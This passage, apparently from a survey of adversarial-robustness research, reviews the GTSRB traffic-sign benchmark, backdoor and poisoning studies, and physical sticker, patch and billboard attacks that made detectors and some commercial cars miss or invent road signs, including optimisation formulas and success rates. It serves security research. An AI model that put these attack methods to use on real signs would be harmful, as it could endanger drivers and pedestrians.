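Stallkamp and colleagues randomly assigned about half the images to a training set, a quarter to a validation set and a quarter to a test set, keeping all frames from the same track together. Otherwise, a classifier could score well by recognising a particular sign from its stickers or background without having learned the class. The training and validation sets now form the official training set of 39,209 images. The test set has 12,630 images, shuffled so that entrants could not use neighbouring frames as a clue.

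### The 2011 competition and the human tests

The competition had two stages. In the first, held in January 2011, the organisers released the validation images without labels and let teams upload their answers over three days. More than 20 teams took part. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues report in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (2011) that a few teams flooded the leaderboard with slight variations of one method, which amounts to tuning it on the test images. The organisers responded by limiting each team to ten submissions.

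Entrants could also have labelled the images by hand, so the second stage used new images and took place live at a conference on 2 August. According to GTSRB's *News* page, teams had about 80 minutes to classify the test set. The score was the share of correct labels, so every mistake counted the same.

| Final stage | Correct |
|---|---|
| Committee of convolutional networks (IDSIA) | 99.46% |
| Best individual person | 99.22% |
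| Average person | 98.84% |
| Single convolutional network (Sermanet and LeCun) | 98.31% |
| Random forest (CAOR) | 96.14% |
| Linear classifier (organisers' baseline) | 95.68% |

The two human scores come from separate experiments. In one, 32 people labelled chunks of up to 400 test images, together covering every image once. Some people may have received harder images than others, so for the other experiment the organisers tested eight people on the same 500 validation images, chose the best, and had that person label the whole test set over several sessions.

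In the first stage, 36 people averaged 98.81% accuracy, just below the best program's 98.98%, according to GTSRB's *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)*. The 2011 paper misprints the human average as 99.81%, which would put people well ahead.

The winning committee averaged the outputs of many networks, each trained on randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled images. It made about 68 errors on the final test set, and the best person made about 99. Stallkamp and colleagues call the difference statistically significant (p = 0.014), but their test treats the images as independent. The 12,630 images show only 421 physical signs, about 30 images per sign, so the gap is about the number of images of a single sign. One overexposed right-of-way sign caused more than 15% of the committee's errors. The committee's lead is therefore less certain than the p-value suggests.

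The best-performing person made no errors on GTSRB images more than 45 pixels across, and over 70% of that person's errors were on speed limit signs, whose digits are hard to read at low resolution. This matters for attack studies because an adversarial example is supposed to be an image that people still classify correctly, and it is doubtful that they can do so for the smallest GTSRB images even before an attack.

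### A benchmark without an attacker

GTSRB is practical for robustness research. Its images are small, so attacks and adversarial training take little compute. Clean accuracy is close to 100%, so almost every error under attack is due to the attack, which was not true of Tiny ImageNet in the 2018 contest. The danger is also easy to explain. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) gives the example of a car that reads a limit of 20 as 70 and speeds up.

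GTSRB has no official threat model, epsilon or set of attacks. Its design would not have allowed a robustness leaderboard either, because entrants submitted a text file with one class number per test image, according to the *Dataset* page, and the organisers never received a model to attack. The *Results* page ranks entries by clean accuracy alone, with 99.71% at the top, and the site stopped taking submissions in July 2020.

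A copy of the dataset on the model-sharing site Hugging Face adds seven damaged versions of the test set, with effects such as noise, motion blur and heavy JPEG compression. These versions are useful for measuring resistance to poor image quality, but a good score on them is weak evidence of resistance to attacks because the damage wasn't designed to fool a particular model.

### Recent studies and their rules

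Recent work on GTSRB covers several problems. Gao and colleagues classify each sign by a vote among three networks of different design. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, use a network to recognise a sign's colour, shape, symbol and text, then infer its class from those attributes. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) deals with patches pasted into the image file.

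*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024; online 2025) studies changes in brightness, using a method from *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020). The method first trains a model $G(x, \delta)$ to change the lighting of an image $x$ by an amount $\delta$, then trains the classifier on the altered images. It sets no limit on how much each pixel can change, because a change from dusk to noon alters every pixel by a large amount.

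| Study | Test images | Input size | Change to the image | Epsilon | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Random half of the official test set | Not given | PGD, 10 steps | 0.03 and 0.05 | 98.35% | 62.20% and 62.17% |
| Chen and Zhao | 2,761 images in 4 merged classes | Not given | PGD, 50 steps, against one attribute at a time | 0.03 to 0.11 | 99.49% | Plotted as a curve |
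| Robey | The 10 largest classes | Not given | Shift from dark to bright images | None | Not applicable | About 50% with standard methods, 10 to 20% better with the new one |
| *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* | 2,000 official test images | 32 and 128 pixels | Digital patch, 2.4% of the image | None | 0.6 and 2.4 points below the undefended networks | 80.9% and 85.7% |

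The last column is not a ranking, because the choice of attack alone can matter more than the defence. At an epsilon of 0.03, the voting system of Gao and colleagues kept 98.15% accuracy under FGSM but only 62.20% under PGD, so testing with FGSM alone would have made it look almost immune.

Even the 62.20% is probably too high. Raising epsilon from 0.03 to 0.05 allows much larger perturbations, yet accuracy hardly changed, and it rose slightly under some voting rules. Athalye and colleagues list a larger epsilon that does not help the attacker as one of five warning signs.

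A simpler voting rule that Gao and colleagues tested, in which each network votes for one label, provides a second clue. The best network, EfficientNetB0, held 57% of the weight in their first experiment, enough to decide every vote alone. They drew a new random half of the images for the attack tests, and the weighted vote and EfficientNetB0 had identical results on the clean versions. But under PGD at 0.03, EfficientNetB0 alone scored 55.5% and the weighted vote 60.7%. The two should have tied if they were tested on the same altered images. The voting systems were probably tested on images less harmful to EfficientNetB0 than those computed directly against it.

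It is fairer to compare voting rules on the same images. There, the preferred rule, which averages the networks' probabilities, beat the weighted vote by only 1.5 points. It also cut the number of dangerous errors, such as mistaking one speed limit for a much higher one, from 62 to 48. It remains unclear how the rule would perform against an attack on all three networks together, like the one TSAIL used in 2017.

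Chen and Zhao reduced the benchmark's 43 classes to four, leaving some out and merging the rest, because the original classes were too similar for their method. The method works like an error-correcting code. If any two classes differ in at least three attributes, an image stays closest to the right class even when an attacker corrupts one attribute. All eight speed limits became one class, so reading 30 as 80 no longer counts as an error, although it is the kind of mistake that makes attacks on traffic signs worrying.

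The attack also targets an attribute rather than the final answer. Even so, the method's advantage over rival models shrank as epsilon grew. Diamond-shaped signs in the subset are always white, so a network can learn to infer colour from shape. An attack on one attribute then disturbs the others. Adversarial training reduced this effect.

Input size also affects the results, but only the patch study in the table reports it. GTSRB images vary in size, so studies have to rescale them, and a larger rescaled image gives an attacker who alters it more values to change. An L-infinity epsilon of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of up to 1.74 on a 32-pixel colour image and up to 6.96 on a 128-pixel one. Two studies with the same epsilon may therefore involve quite different tasks.

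A patch attack has no epsilon because the attacker may change the pixels inside the patch freely. The patch study builds on PatchCleanser, a defence that covers parts of the image with masks and compares the network's predictions. Ordinary networks often misclassify masked signs, so PatchCleanser could guarantee a correct prediction on only 1.7% of the images with the smaller network and 4.8% with the larger one. Training the networks on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%.

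These guarantees hold against any patch of the tested size. The 80.9% and 85.7% in the table are less reliable, because that test used patches designed to fool the undefended networks, without accounting for the masks. The true robust accuracy on those images must lie between the guaranteed and measured figures, which are 53.5% and 80.9% for the smaller network. This range is wide, but none of the other studies in the table gives a lower bound.

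Comparing defences within one study avoids some of these problems. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests several defences against sticker patterns and shadows. JPEG compression raised one network's accuracy under the sticker attack by 8.74 points, but the simple image-processing defences consistently made shadows more harmful. Random resizing and padding, the idea behind the second-placed defence of 2017, lowered clean accuracy on GTSRB by up to 22.63 points. The study reports results for the best setting found for each defence, which tends to overstate how well all of them work.

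### Near-duplicates on both sides of a split

Some researchers split the 39,209 training images into new training and test sets instead of using the official test set. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong, 2025) uses 31,367 images for training and 7,842 for testing in its main experiments. It reports only the sizes of the two sets, but these are enough to show that at least one track was split between them.

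Each track has 30 images. The official training set is one image short of 1,307 full tracks, so one track must have 29. Any set of whole tracks must therefore contain a multiple of 30 images, or one fewer. But

$$31{,}367 = 1{,}045 \times 30 + 17 \qquad\qquad 7{,}842 = 261 \times 30 + 12$$

At least one physical sign is therefore in both sets. The set sizes don't prove that more signs are shared, but they are exactly what an 80/20 split of individual images would give. If the split was random, a typical test image has about 23 of the other 29 pictures of the same sign in the training set.

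The reported clean accuracy fits this explanation. Hapuarachchi and colleagues trained a standard ResNet-18 for 20 epochs and got 99.90% accuracy, with about eight errors. That is better than the top entry on the official leaderboard, whose network was tested on signs it had never seen.

Chen and Zhao also split tracks between sets. Their test set has 2,761 images, one more than a multiple of 30, so it cannot consist of whole 30-image tracks, and their three sets are in the ratio 8 to 1 to 1. Gao and colleagues split tracks too when they halved the official test set, but they used the first half only to choose three voting weights, so the overlap cannot have done much harm.

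The patch study used 26,640 training images, which is exactly 888 tracks and matches the half of the data that the organisers first released in 2010. It tested on official test images, so its training and test data should not overlap. Its networks had about a third fewer training images than the official set provides, which is another difference between the studies. Overlap is easy to avoid because the official training files are grouped by track.

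### Attacks on the training data

GTSRB is also commonly used to test attacks that take place before training. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small coloured square, to some of the training images and gives those images a chosen label. The trained network works normally unless the trigger appears, in which case it returns that label. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced the idea in *BadNets* (2017), where one of the triggers was a sticker on an American stop sign.

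*Neural Cleanse* (2019), a method for finding backdoors, used GTSRB as one of its test cases. For each label, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network return that label on any image. If one label needs a far smaller pattern than the rest, the network probably has a backdoor. Entrants in the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022 had to tell clean networks from backdoored ones, and some of the networks were GTSRB classifiers.

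Results for backdoors depend on how much of the training data the attacker controls. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) compares attacks on GTSRB after the defender has trained the network further (fine-tuning) to remove the backdoor. Under one type of fine-tuning, an older attack called SSBA succeeded 90.09% of the time when it had altered 5% of the training images, but only 61.17% of the time at 0.5%. The new attack succeeded 74.81% of the time at 5% and 84.12% at 0.5%. A benchmark's ranking of the two attacks would therefore depend on which share it used.

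Hapuarachchi and colleagues study poisoning without a trigger, where the aim is to make the trained network useless. They use error-minimising perturbations, an existing method that reverses the inner part of adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[ \min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner step now looks for the perturbation that makes an image easiest to classify rather than hardest. Hapuarachchi and colleagues computed one such perturbation for each class and added it to all training images of that class. The network can then classify the training images by the added pattern without learning what the signs look like. Training accuracy is high, but the network fails on clean images, which lack the pattern.

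| Epsilon | Accuracy after poisoning | With image transformations | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 52.10% | 99.86% | 98.93% |
| 8/255 | 22.38% | 99.59% | 98.87% |
| 16/255 | 10.6% | 96.05% | 91.52% |

Without poisoning, accuracy was 99.90%. The proposed remedy transforms the poisoned images before training. Converting them to greyscale was enough at the two smaller epsilons, because it destroys much of the pattern by replacing each pixel's three colour values with one. At 16/255, the defender also had to vary the colours and invert the images. Both remedies were tested on the overlapping split, so the accuracies are probably somewhat too high, but the fall from 99.90% to 10.6% is too large for the overlap to explain.

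Hapuarachchi and colleagues also trained a small network to detect poisoned images, and it was right more than 99% of the time. However, it learned from examples of the same attack, so it might well miss a different one.

A serious weakness of the attack is that it requires control of nearly all the training data. When Hapuarachchi and colleagues poisoned 95% of the images instead of all of them, accuracy returned to above 90%. This also weakens the case for the remedy, which adds transformations until accuracy on a clean set of images reaches a target. The clean set in the experiment had 7,842 images, and moving about a fifth of them into the training set should be enough to defeat most of the attack.

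## Physical attacks on traffic signs

Most of the GTSRB studies alter image files, but someone who wants to mislead a passing car has to alter the sign itself. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) designed black and white stickers for this purpose in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Two classifiers usually labeled a real stop sign as a speed limit sign when the stickers were on it.

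### Stickers on a stop sign

Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), searches for a single pattern that works across many photographs of the same sign:

$$\min_\delta \; \lambda\,\|M \cdot \delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS}(M\cdot\delta) + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where stickers may go and 0 everywhere else, which keeps the perturbation $\delta$ on the sign and can give it the outline of graffiti. Each $x_i$ is a picture of the sign at a different distance, angle or brightness, with some of this variation photographed and some added digitally. The function $T_i$ applies to the perturbation the same distortion that the sign has in $x_i$, so a rotated sign gets a rotated perturbation. The loss $J$ falls as the model $f_\theta$ becomes more likely to return the attacker's chosen label $y^*$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for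 large perturbations. NPS, the non-printability score, rises when the perturbation contains colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

Eykholt and colleagues decided where to put the stickers by first running the search over the whole sign, with a penalty that favours changing few pixels. They then repeated the search with a mask that limited changes to the areas where the first search had concentrated them.

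The attack was white-box and targeted two classifiers that the group had trained. They trained LISA-CNN, a small network with three convolutional layers, on the 17 most common sign types in LISA, a US dataset. It classified 91% of the test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN has a larger, publicly available design, and the group trained it on GTSRB. They had no German stop sign to put stickers on, so they replaced the German stop signs with American ones from LISA. GTSRB-CNN's accuracy was 95.7%, about the same as the linear baseline in the 2011 competition, so it was not a strong classifier even by 2011 standards.

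For the stationary tests, the group photographed each sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. For the drive-by tests, they filmed with a phone from a car that approached at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. They cropped each picture to the sign before classification. An attack counted as successful only if the model returned the chosen label and had classified the unaltered sign correctly under the same conditions.

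| Change to the sign | Classifier | Chosen label | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | Not given |
| Abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
| Poster altering the arrow of a right-turn sign | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.3% | Not given |

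Each stationary test used only 15 photographs, so each photograph accounts for almost seven percentage points of the result. Four of the graffiti stickers' five failures occurred at five feet, where the camera could see the rest of the sign best.

Precise cropping also helped the attack. When the group cropped the pictures less precisely, the abstract stickers produced the chosen label 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. But any wrong label on a stop sign is dangerous, and the stickers still produced a wrong label 90% of the time on LISA-CNN and 100% on GTSRB-CNN.

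### The dispute over detectors

A car's camera captures a whole street, so the car needs an object detector, which draws a box around each object in a scene and labels it, rather than just a classifier. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the published pictures and videos of the altered signs. Both detectors found every altered stop sign in the pictures, and in the videos they recognised the altered signs about as well as real ones.

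Lu and colleagues attributed the difference to cropping. Cropping a sign tightly and resizing it to 32 by 32 pixels makes a distant sign look much like a near one, so changes in distance and angle hardly affect the pattern. A detector draws its own boxes imprecisely, so the pattern appears shifted and at different sizes. YOLO also uses pixels outside the box, which may show that the object stands on a post beside a road.

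The looser crops in the original study support part of this criticism. But the stickers were designed for LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, so testing them on YOLO was a transfer attack between very different models. The attack's failure is poor evidence that detectors could withstand a pattern designed for them. Lu and colleagues said only that nobody had yet produced such a pattern.

*ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) attacked Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes many regions that might contain an object and then classifies each one. A single sign can fall within several overlapping regions, so the attack has to mislead the classifier in all of them. Chen and colleagues averaged the loss over the regions and over random changes in the sign's position, size and angle. They altered only the red part of the sign so that people could still read the white lettering. In indoor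 photographs taken from up to 40 feet away, their more conspicuous pattern made the detector report a person instead of a stop sign 87% of the time.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapted RP2 to a version of YOLO that divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell. To hide a stop sign, the attack must keep all 1,805 boxes from reporting it. The new loss is therefore the highest stop-sign probability in any box $b$ of any cell $s$:

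$$J_d(x) = \max_{s,\,b} P(s, b, \text{stop sign})$$

They also varied the sign's size and position in the training pictures much more than before. Their stickers made the detector miss the sign in 85% of video frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors, and a poster covering the sign did so in 85.6% indoors and 72.5% outdoors. The poster also transferred to Faster R-CNN, which missed the sign in 85.9% of indoor frames and 40.2% of outdoor ones.

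These results showed that a printed pattern can fool a detector at distances of up to about 30 feet. They also confirmed that detectors need a different attack from classifiers. Success rates were lower outdoors, especially for transfer, which suggested that they would depend heavily on the test conditions.

### APRICOT: photographs of printed patches

Each group had printed its own signs and filmed them with its own camera, so their success rates were hard to compare. In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) at the US research organisation MITRE published a shared set of photographs that anyone can run through a detector. They computed 60 adversarial patches, one round and one square for each combination of ten target objects and three detectors. The detectors were trained on COCO, a large dataset of everyday scenes, and the targets included apples, clocks and people. A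 successful patch makes the detector report an object that isn't there.

Twenty volunteers took the printed patches, each ten inches across, to public places and used their phones to take 1,011 photographs, which vary widely in distance, angle and light. Braunegg and colleagues count a "fooling event" when a detector detects an object with more than 30% confidence and the object's bounding box overlaps the patch and is no more than twice its size. The event is targeted if the predicted class is the one the patch was designed to produce.

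They had also pasted the patches digitally into COCO images. The table compares the two sets of results for patches tested on the detector used to compute them.

| Detector | Intended object, pasted | Intended object, photographed | Any object, pasted | Any object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

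The printed and photographed patches were far less effective than the pasted ones, but they were also much smaller. They typically filled about 2% of the image, while pasted patches filled between 5% and 25%. When a Faster R-CNN patch filled less than 10% of the image, the detector predicted the intended object in 7% of the pasted images and 15% of the photographs. For that detector, the smaller size probably explains most of the drop from 50% to 17%.

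Success with any object is also hard to interpret. Detectors often labelled square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts. Brightly coloured card without an adversarial pattern might have caused some of the same errors.

APRICOT is also useful for testing defences. Braunegg and colleagues trained a patch detector on images with patches pasted in, and it found 98% of the patches in APRICOT's photographs. A detector trained on patches of random noise did equally well, so both had probably learned to look for colourful, busy shapes. An attacker could avoid detection by making the patch plainer. *Segment and Complete* (2021) later added the exact outline of every patch, which helps test defences that remove patches from the image.

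### REAP: patches rendered onto real signs

APRICOT's patches are fixed, so it cannot show how a new defence would fare against a patch designed to defeat it. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, built a benchmark that draws any patch onto photographs of real signs. It covers 14,651 signs in 8,433 street scenes from around the world, taken from a collection called Mapillary Vistas. For each sign, the program

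1. finds the outline and marks reference points on it, usually four,
2. uses these points to work out how a flat patch would look from the camera's angle,
3. compares the sign's pixel values with those of a standard image to estimate contrast $\alpha$ and brightness $\beta$, and
4. replaces each pixel value $P$ of the patch with $\alpha P + \beta$ before drawing it on the sign.

Gradients pass through all the drawing steps, so an attacker can optimise a patch for its final appearance. To test how realistic the drawn patches are, Hingun and colleagues photographed 44 pairs of signs with and without a printed patch, then drew the same patch on the image of the bare sign. They compared the corner positions and colours of the real and drawn patches, but not how often each fools a detector.

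The attack success rate is the share of correctly recognised signs that a detector misses or mislabels once a patch is added. The attacker has white-box access but must use the same patch for every sign of a class. For comparison, Hingun and colleagues imitated the common earlier practice of placing a standard drawing of a sign on random backgrounds, with a slight rotation and no adjustment for lighting. The table gives success rates for a version of REAP with 11 sign classes. The small patch is 10 inches square, and the large one is two rectangles of 10 by 20 inches.

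| Detector | Small patch, drawn sign | Small patch, REAP | Large patch, drawn sign | Large patch, REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9% | 5.1% | 98.8% | 53.6% |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 73.4% | 12.7% | 98.9% | 64.3% |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 22.6% | 0.1% | 52.7% | 4.3% |

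Realistic drawing roughly halved the success of small patches against undefended detectors and reduced it by much more against adversarially trained ones. The simpler test also poorly predicted which classes of sign were easiest to attack. Lighting mattered more than geometry. Without the lighting adjustment, success rose by 23 points against YOLOF and 14 against Faster R-CNN, probably because a patch on a sign in shadow then kept its full brightness and contrast.

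Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches are less of a threat than researchers had believed, which is fair for small patches. But large patches, about the size used in earlier sign studies, still succeeded more than 80% of the time against undefended detectors. Hingun and colleagues discount these because people would notice them, but people can notice a sticker without removing it, and the original stickers were meant to pass for ordinary graffiti.

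The results for adversarial training are less certain. On the full benchmark, with 100 classes, the adversarially trained DINO missed 9.4% of clean signs but only 1.8% of those with a small patch. Hingun and colleagues suspect that the model had overfitted to the patches used in training. When they computed a separate patch for every sign, the attack's success rate on the 11-class version rose only from 0.1% to 2.7%, but they still call their conclusion tentative.

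### Tests on commercial cars

Even realistic benchmarks test detectors that researchers can download. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system, using altered speed limit signs, but results from one system reveal little about others.

For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study for the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four of these five cars, all from model years 2023 or 2024: a Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. By agreement with the manufacturers, the group did not say which one it left out. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both.

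Wang and colleagues focused on hiding attacks, which make a system miss a real sign. They reimplemented three published ones: the detector version of RP2, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). They computed each attack on two surrogate models, which gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. They drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park and watched the car's display.

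Two of the 30 combinations succeeded every time and the rest never did. Both hid a stop sign from the same car, the one that recognised both kinds of sign. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer between academic models.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues showed a sign to each stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars kept treating the sign as present until they had passed that spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed throughout the approach, because the car remembers a sign after one brief detection. An appearing attack, which makes the system report a sign that isn't there, needs to succeed only once.

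If a car has $m$ separate chances to detect a sign and an attack succeeds at each with probability $x$, the overall success rates are

$$\text{hiding: } x^m \qquad\qquad \text{appearing: } 1-(1-x)^m$$

If each of five attempts has a 50% chance of success, a hiding attack, which must succeed every time, works about 3% of the time, while an appearing attack, which must succeed only once, works about 97% of the time. Most earlier studies would have reported 50% for both because they averaged over frames or distances.

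Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of these formulas to success rates they measured at different distances from a stop sign. The figures below are for white-box hiding attacks.

| Attack | Average over distances | Estimate for a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, so the car had several chances to detect it. The formulas can also reverse a comparison. In transfer tests, SIB's hiding attack had a higher average than its appearing attack, but the estimates that account for memory were 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for appearing.

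These estimates probably exaggerate the effect of memory. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each chance is independent, but a pattern that fools a camera at one moment is likely to fool it at the next. Memory also can't explain all the failed attacks on the real cars. The car without memory resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the car that two attacks fooled had memory.

The low speed may also have helped the cars by giving them much longer to detect each sign than they would have in normal traffic. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, compared with less than four at 30 mph. The hiding attacks might therefore have worked better at higher speeds.

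### Attacks from late 2025

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, an attack that makes a detector report a sign where there is none. This kind of attack is easier against systems that remember the signs they have detected. DiffSign uses an image generator to produce images that resemble logos or street art but that a detector classifies as traffic signs. An attacker could print one on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van. The method searches for images that raise one detector's sign score, while a second term in the objective discourages features that people would recognise, such as the word "STOP".

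In simulations, eight detectors classified DiffSign's images as a stop sign 82.7% of the time on average. The average for SIB's images was 17.0%, because they succeeded 98.6% of the time on the detector they were computed on but usually less than 5% of the time on the others. In physical tests with printed images, DiffSign averaged 83.3%.

Ma and colleagues also drove two commercial cars past their images, ten times per scenario, and cleared the cars' memory between runs. In 97% of the runs, the car displayed a sign that wasn't there, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning of children crossing. This high rate fits Wang and colleagues' argument that appearing attacks are easier, but the two studies used different attacks and possibly different cars.

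In a survey of 121 people, 21% took DiffSign's image for a real stop sign, while 90% recognized a genuine one as real. Some of the image's success in fooling models may therefore come from its resemblance to a real sign. Only 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life.

Defences that look for patches did worse here than on APRICOT. NutNet reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs. With NAPGuard, the detector still found 97% of genuine signs, but the attack succeeded 83% of the time.

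In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) returned to attacking classifiers of cropped signs. Their patch is a thin ring along the edge of the sign, which leaves the number or symbol visible. A network generates the ring and matches its colours and texture to the sign. They trained four classifiers on TSRD, a dataset with 58 classes of traffic sign: ResNet18, ResNet50, MobileNetV3 and a GTSRB-CNN. The GTSRB-CNN has the same architecture as the 2017 classifier but was trained on different signs, so its results don't measure accuracy on the German benchmark.

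All four models classified at least 96.8% of unaltered test images correctly. In digital white-box tests on 265 images, the attack's best success rates over 100 rounds of training ranged from 80.1% on ResNet50 to 92.0% on MobileNetV3. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best round for each model.

For the physical test, Ji and colleagues chose the examples that had transferred best, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. They cropped the photographs before classifying them. The attack succeeded 78.3% of the time on the GTSRB-CNN design, for which they had computed the patches, and between 43.3% and 51.7% of the time on the other three. The success rate fell with distance.

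### From a cropped sign to a car

The edge patches, like the original stickers, show that a printed pattern can fool a classifier that is given a cropped image of the sign. To make a car miss the sign, the pattern also has to fool a detector whose weights the attacker probably doesn't have. If the car remembers signs it has already detected, the pattern has to work throughout the approach, starting tens of metres away. A high success rate on cropped signs is therefore weak evidence that a car would miss the sign.

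Tests on academic detectors come closer to real conditions, but they also poorly predicted how attacks would perform on the cars that Wang and colleagues tested. FTE failed in all 30 runs on the cars, although its original paper reported 89.8% success in transfer attacks. RP2 had a reported transfer rate of only 18.9%, but one version hid the stop sign from one car in all three runs.

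## Tests with no limit on the size of the change

Most digital tests limit attackers to changes that people would hardly notice, but an attack can also be easy to see, such as a sticker on a stop sign. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that this limit has little to do with security, because real attackers can usually submit whatever they like.

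### The objection to small perturbations

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they may submit and looked for a real system to match each set of rules.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image with changes nobody can detect | None found |
| A given image with any change that keeps its content | A pirated stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Anything that looks unsuspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past a face-recognition camera and guards |
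| Anything that carries the attacker's content | Spam sent as a picture |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Attackers do not always need to keep their changes small. Someone who pirates a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, and viewers will put up with it. A spammer creates the image from scratch, so there is no original against which to measure the change. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works against every model.

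Small-perturbation tests also exclude some changes that people barely notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel, for instance, is a large change in both L2 and L-infinity for most images.

Carlini and colleagues defend small-perturbation tests as a minimum that any robust model should meet. Gilmer and colleagues point out that meeting it can lower accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training usually does this, and a classifier that resists faint changes but misreads ordinary stop signs more often is not obviously an improvement.

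The objection is strong against claims that a high score at a small epsilon proves security, but weaker when the tests are treated only as a minimum requirement. Small changes also have a practical advantage because they leave the correct label the same, so nobody has to check each altered image. A test without a limit needs another way to establish what each image shows.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

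*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, September 2018) proposed a contest in which a model had to tell birds from bicycles. Most of the group worked at Google Brain, and one of them, Ian Goodfellow, had also co-written the critique by Gilmer and colleagues. An attacker could submit any picture that people judged to show a bird or a bicycle. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) gives new photographs, 3D renderings, edited composites and the output of image generators as examples.

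At least three people would check each submitted image. It was valid only if all of them were certain that it showed either a bird or a bicycle, but not both. The object had to fill at least half of the picture, with no part hidden or cut off, and drawings and toys did not count. These conditions favoured the defender by ruling out images such as a bird on a bicycle or a tiny, distant object.

A model could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and it lost if it labelled even one valid image of a bird as a bicycle, or the reverse. To stop models from abstaining on everything, the organisers required each to label at least 80% of a private set of clean images and abstain on the rest, without any errors. A model could abstain on every image that an attacker submitted.

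Attackers would have the model's code and weights. Every few weeks, a review board would choose promising defences and attach a small prize for breaking each one. Teams could also fund the prize for their own defence and get the money back if nobody broke it. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize pool, and the other half would go to attackers. Brown and colleagues did not set the size of the pool.

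This standard is much harder to meet than robust accuracy. A model with 99% robust accuracy would top most leaderboards, but one valid image would be enough to defeat it in this test.

Brown and colleagues also estimated what share of all possible images small-perturbation tests cover. They counted the images within 16 out of 255 of any ImageNet test picture and put the share at about one in $10^{4494}$, but their own formula gives about one in $10^{47354}$. Neither number is a good measure of the danger, because almost all possible images are noise that nobody would call a bird.

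### The warm-up

Before opening the contest, the organisers wanted proof that models could withstand three fixed attacks. The first two were SPSA with an L-infinity limit and the Boundary Attack with an L2 limit. SPSA, by Uesato and colleagues, estimates gradients from pairs of queries. The third attack tried many combinations of rotating and shifting the image.

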